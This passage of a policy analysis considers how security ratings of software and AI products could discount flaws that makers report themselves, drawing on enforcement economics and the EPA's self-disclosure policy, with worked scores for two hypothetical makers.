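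A maker can easily manipulate its average repair time. If it takes 90 days to fix each of ten serious flaws, its median repair time is 90 days. If it also fixes 40 trivial flaws in two days each, the median drops to two days. It can also record a later discovery date for flaws its own staff found, close awkward reports as duplicates, or ship a weak fix quickly. A rater could limit this by counting only reports whose dates come from outsiders, publishing the slowest repair times along with the median, and retesting some of the fixes.

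A rater can check advisories more easily than it can catch silent fixes. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the forum that incomplete product details leave customers unsure whether a flaw affects them, and a program could scan each record for those details. To find silent fixes in software that customers install, the rater could compare successive versions and look for security repairs that no advisory mentions, but it can't do this for software on the maker's servers.

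None of the published formulas for the ratings compared earlier score makers on how quickly they fix their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would publish how long jailbreaks take to fix.

### Charging less for flaws the maker reports

Regulators often give lighter penalties to companies that report their own offences. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much lighter the penalty should be. Suppose an offender who says nothing has a probability *p* of getting caught and then pays *s*, while one who confesses pays *r*. Confessing is at least as good if:

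*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If offenders have a 20% chance of getting caught and being fined 50, the regulator can reduce the fine to 10 for those who confess. The offence then costs 10 on average either way, so the discount doesn't encourage more of it. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who confess, and offenders who dislike risk would rather pay 10 for certain than risk a fine of 50.

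A rater could apply this by deducting one point for each flaw that an outsider finds and less for each one that the maker reports. If outsiders find a tenth of the flaws a maker leaves in place, the deduction for a self-reported flaw should be at most 0.1 points. At that maximum, A loses 5.4 points for its 54 published flaws and 4 for the tester's findings, or 9.4 in all. B loses 1 point for its published flaws and 18 for the tester's findings, or 19 in all.

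A smaller discount could produce the right ranking and still discourage looking for flaws. At 0.25 points per self-reported flaw, the penalties are 17.5 and 20.5, so A still ranks higher. But each flaw A finds and reports adds 0.25 points to its penalty, whereas leaving it undiscovered would have added 0.1 on average.

The deduction for a published flaw should be even smaller if A could have fixed the flaw silently. Once A has repaired it, testers can't find it in the current version, so outsiders discover a silent fix only if they compare versions or already knew about the flaw. If the chance of that is 2%, the rater should deduct no more than 0.02 points when A publishes the flaw. Alternatively, the rater could deduct five points for every silent fix that outsiders expose, which would raise the limit back to 0.1. For products on the maker's own servers, the chance of discovery is close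 to zero, so in practice the rater would have to deduct nothing for a flaw that the maker has reported and repaired. That seems acceptable if the rater also runs its own tests, because a maker that leaves many flaws in its product would still score badly.

### When the company has to look first

Kaplow and Shavell's offenders already know what they have done, but a software maker has to search for its flaws. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied that situation in pollution control. One of their examples is the brewer Coors, which reviewed its Colorado plant at its own expense and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

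An internal investigation creates documents and witnesses, so a company that looks for violations is more likely to get caught for any it doesn't fix. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's numerical example, the chance of detection is 30% for a company that has investigated and 15% for one that hasn't. If the harm is 100 and the fine is 333, the company that has investigated expects to pay 100, but the other expects to pay only 50. Companies therefore investigate too little. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three remedies.

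One way is to charge less for violations that companies disclose. The regulator charges 667 for a violation it discovers and 100 for one the company reports. A company that hasn't looked for violations now expects to pay 100. A company that has looked and found one would expect to pay 200 if it kept quiet, so it reports the violation and pays 100.

Another option is to set the fine according to how the regulator found the violation. In the example, a revealing internal document exposes 70% of the investigating companies that get caught, and 20% of the other companies that do. If the fine is 133 when there is such a document and 800 when there isn't, both kinds of company expect to pay 100. (The paper gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the sums work only if it is one and a third times the harm.) A rater could similarly deduct less for a flaw that appears in the maker's own test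 records. Buyers might find that hard to accept, since a maker that knew about a flaw and didn't fix it would lose fewer points than one that never looked.

The third remedy is an extra fine for ignorance, which the regulator charges when it finds a harm that the company would have fixed if it had known. This may suit AI products best, because raters can often tell which flaws a maker could have found. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI publishes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that consists entirely of defences other developers already use. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a model that falls short can be broken with techniques its peers already defend against. A rater could deduct more for those failures than for a jailbreak nobody had thought of.

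None of the ratings compared earlier has a formal discount for flaws the maker reports. If one did, makers would have a reason to claim, truthfully or not, that their own staff had found a flaw first, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Claude Code. The rater would need dated evidence, such as a sealed report filed with a third party. It should also count flaws found through a bug bounty as found by the maker, because the maker paid for the search.

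### What happened when EPA tried leniency

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that report their own violations of environmental law. EPA lists nine conditions for its Audit Policy. The company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, and the law must not already have required that check. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days and before a regulator would probably have found it anyway. It normally has 60 days to correct the problem, and it must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. Repeat violations don't qualify, nor do violations that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent danger or broke an existing order.

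A company that meets all nine conditions doesn't pay the "gravity" part of the fine, which EPA bases on the seriousness of the violation. If it meets the other conditions but found the violation without a systematic search, it gets 75% off that part. EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) explains that this stops companies from undercutting law-abiding competitors by delaying compliance. The agency also promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations.

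Nearly 28,000 facilities reported violations between 1995 and 2020, according to agency figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. But many of the reports may have been trivial. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the policy's early cases with those from ordinary enforcement:

| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% of violations | 17.0% of violations |
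| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine, before any Audit Policy discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency proceedings; $527,236 in federal court |

EPA publicised one set of 600 violations, 511 of which were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

The design of the discount may explain this. In Pfaff and colleagues' calculation, reporting saves a company money only if the share of the fine that EPA waives is larger than the company's chance of escaping detection. A company saves little by neglecting paperwork, so EPA can waive most of the fine. It may save a lot by not buying pollution equipment, and EPA can take back those savings as part of the fine. Pfaff and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because the data rarely separated that part of the fine from the rest. Paperwork violations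 still seemed to dominate disclosures years later. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports that more than half of about 545 disclosures a year through EPA's online system came under emergency-planning law, the area of the GTE case.

A rater can use the same calculation to set the discount for reporting a flaw. If outsiders would find a tenth of the flaws, reporting has to remove more than 90% of the deduction. EPA's 75% discount would be enough only if outsiders found more than a quarter of them.

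Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their enforcement away from these companies. Fewer inspections alone could reduce recorded violations, so the environmental result is more convincing than the compliance result. Companies that volunteer may have been improving anyway, and the study doesn't show that a discount would lead a reluctant company to improve.

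Fear of getting caught seems to strongly affect whether companies report themselves. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), an earlier version of the study, reviewed research showing that companies were more likely to do so after recent inspections or enforcement actions. For the same reason, leniency in a rating would probably work best alongside outside testing.

Companies also need to know that they will get the discount. Critics of the EPA policy complained that it was only a guideline that companies could not enforce. In 2025, the US Justice Department's Criminal Division began to guarantee that it would not prosecute companies that report themselves, provided there are no aggravating factors. Previously, it had offered only a presumption against prosecution (Crowell & Moring's *Aligning with EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy*). A rater can offer similar certainty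 by publishing its formula.

### Trivial reports

A rater that awarded points for each disclosure would encourage reports like GTE's. If it added half a point for every published flaw, B could publish 40 harmless ones and gain 20 points, more than the 18 it lost in the independent test. Under a 90% discount, B would instead lose four points for the same 40 reports. The rater should therefore reduce the penalty for disclosure but not reward it.

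Companies can also use trivial reports as a distraction. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might disclose its lesser harms, or even invent moderate ones, to keep the regulator away from the worst. A rater would encourage this if it tested makers less because they reported a lot. EPA's experience suggests that companies do have this incentive, since regulators turned their attention away from those that disclosed.

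### Treating missing evidence as uncertainty

A product that nobody has tested shouldn't get the best score, and a clean test shouldn't count as proof of safety. If a tester has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, there is about a 5% chance that they will find none in a product with 28 flaws. FAR.AI already avoids treating the models it couldn't break as proven safe.

The rater could publish a range instead of a single number. If testers put the same effort into both products and found 4 flaws in A's and 18 in B's, the 95% ranges for remaining flaws would be roughly 10 to 100 for A and 110 to 280 for B. An untested product would get a range wide enough to cover both. If an insurer set its premium by the upper end, A would have a good reason to invite testers, because testing would rule out the highest counts.

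RiskRubric's confidence index, which counts testers, is a step in this direction, but a maker could try to raise it with several shallow tests. A range based on how much of the product each tester examined, and how thoroughly, would be harder to manipulate.

This rule is hard on small makers and volunteer projects that can't pay for tests. Scoring their products at the average for similar products would help them, but any maker that suspected its product was worse than average would then avoid testing. Showing the range and marking the product as untested at least lets each buyer decide how cautious to be.

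### Credit for inviting scrutiny

The Future of Life Institute's index already gives companies credit for bug bounties and for reporting incidents. Raters could also credit safe harbours and published test results. Such credit measures whether a company lets people look for flaws, and it is the rule most likely to improve outsiders' access.

Companies can earn credit for looking for flaws without looking hard, though. A company could offer a bounty with a tiny budget, or one with the restrictive terms that some AI developers already use. It could also run ten tests and publish only the two best results. A rater could require companies to register each test before running it and to publish the result whatever it is. For bounties, the rater could check how much the company paid and whether finders may discuss a flaw publicly after it is fixed.

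Even deserved credit for openness can hide danger if the rater adds it to the safety score. Suppose products A and B start with deductions of 4 and 18 from the independent test, and the rater gives back 15 points for a bounty with a safe harbour. If only B opens one, its deduction falls to 3, and it ranks as safer than A despite having four and a half times as many flaws. The rater can avoid this by grading openness separately, or by using it only to rank products with similar test results.

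### The rules applied to A and B

Lower scores are better in this table, which assumes that both makers found their published flaws themselves.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Easiest way to game it | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of published flaws | 54 | 10 | Search less or publish less | Coalition, with weights |
| Equal-effort test | 4 | 18 | Tune the product to the test | FAR.AI, F5 and Snyk, for AI models |
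| Same test, twice the effort on A | 8 | 18 | Steer testers towards competitors | A risk whenever raters pool outside findings |
| Flaws used by attackers | 2 | 9 | Monitor for attacks less | No rating relies on it alone |
| Median repair time, if equally fast | 30 days | 30 days | Add many easy repairs | Proposed for jailbreaks |
| 90% discount for self-reported flaws, plus equal-effort test | 9.4 | 19 | Claim an outsider's finding | None |
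| Range of remaining flaws | 10–100 | 110–280 | Buy several shallow tests | Partly, in RiskRubric's confidence index |
| Equal-effort test, with credit for B's bounty | 4 | 3 | Open a token programme | Future of Life Institute credits bounties |

### Cost, access and danger today

Equal-effort testing is expensive, and FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that jailbreaks cost the most to find in the safest models. Using human experts and testing whole systems would add to the cost. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE forum that many researchers lack the money and infrastructure to use the best AI models for security work.

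A regulator with a small budget can inspect a random sample and impose large fines on the offenders it catches, an approach Kaplow and Shavell's model relies on. Random sampling works less well for a rating, because buyers want to know about every product, and two equally flawed products would get very different scores if the rater tested only one. Random checks could still discourage cheating if the rater used them to verify makers' own test results.

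Someone also has to pay for the testing. A maker that chooses and pays its tester may pick a lenient one. An insurer has more reason to want an accurate result and can spread the cost across its customers, but the maker may refuse to give it access. The rater could then widen the product's rating range and explain why.

A discount for disclosure also conflicts with the buyer's need to know what is dangerous today. If A reports a serious flaw that it hasn't fixed, its customers are at risk however honest A has been. The rater could keep a current warning that gives every unfixed flaw its full weight, and a separate long-term score that gives A the discount. The warning would stop applying to customers once they install the repair.

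The warning could still reduce A's sales, so A has some reason to stay silent until a fix is ready. Coordinated disclosure already allows that delay for most software flaws. But a maker can rarely fix a jailbreak completely, so the warning could stay up indefinitely. For jailbreaks, the rater would do better to publish how much effort an attack takes and update the figure as the safeguards change.
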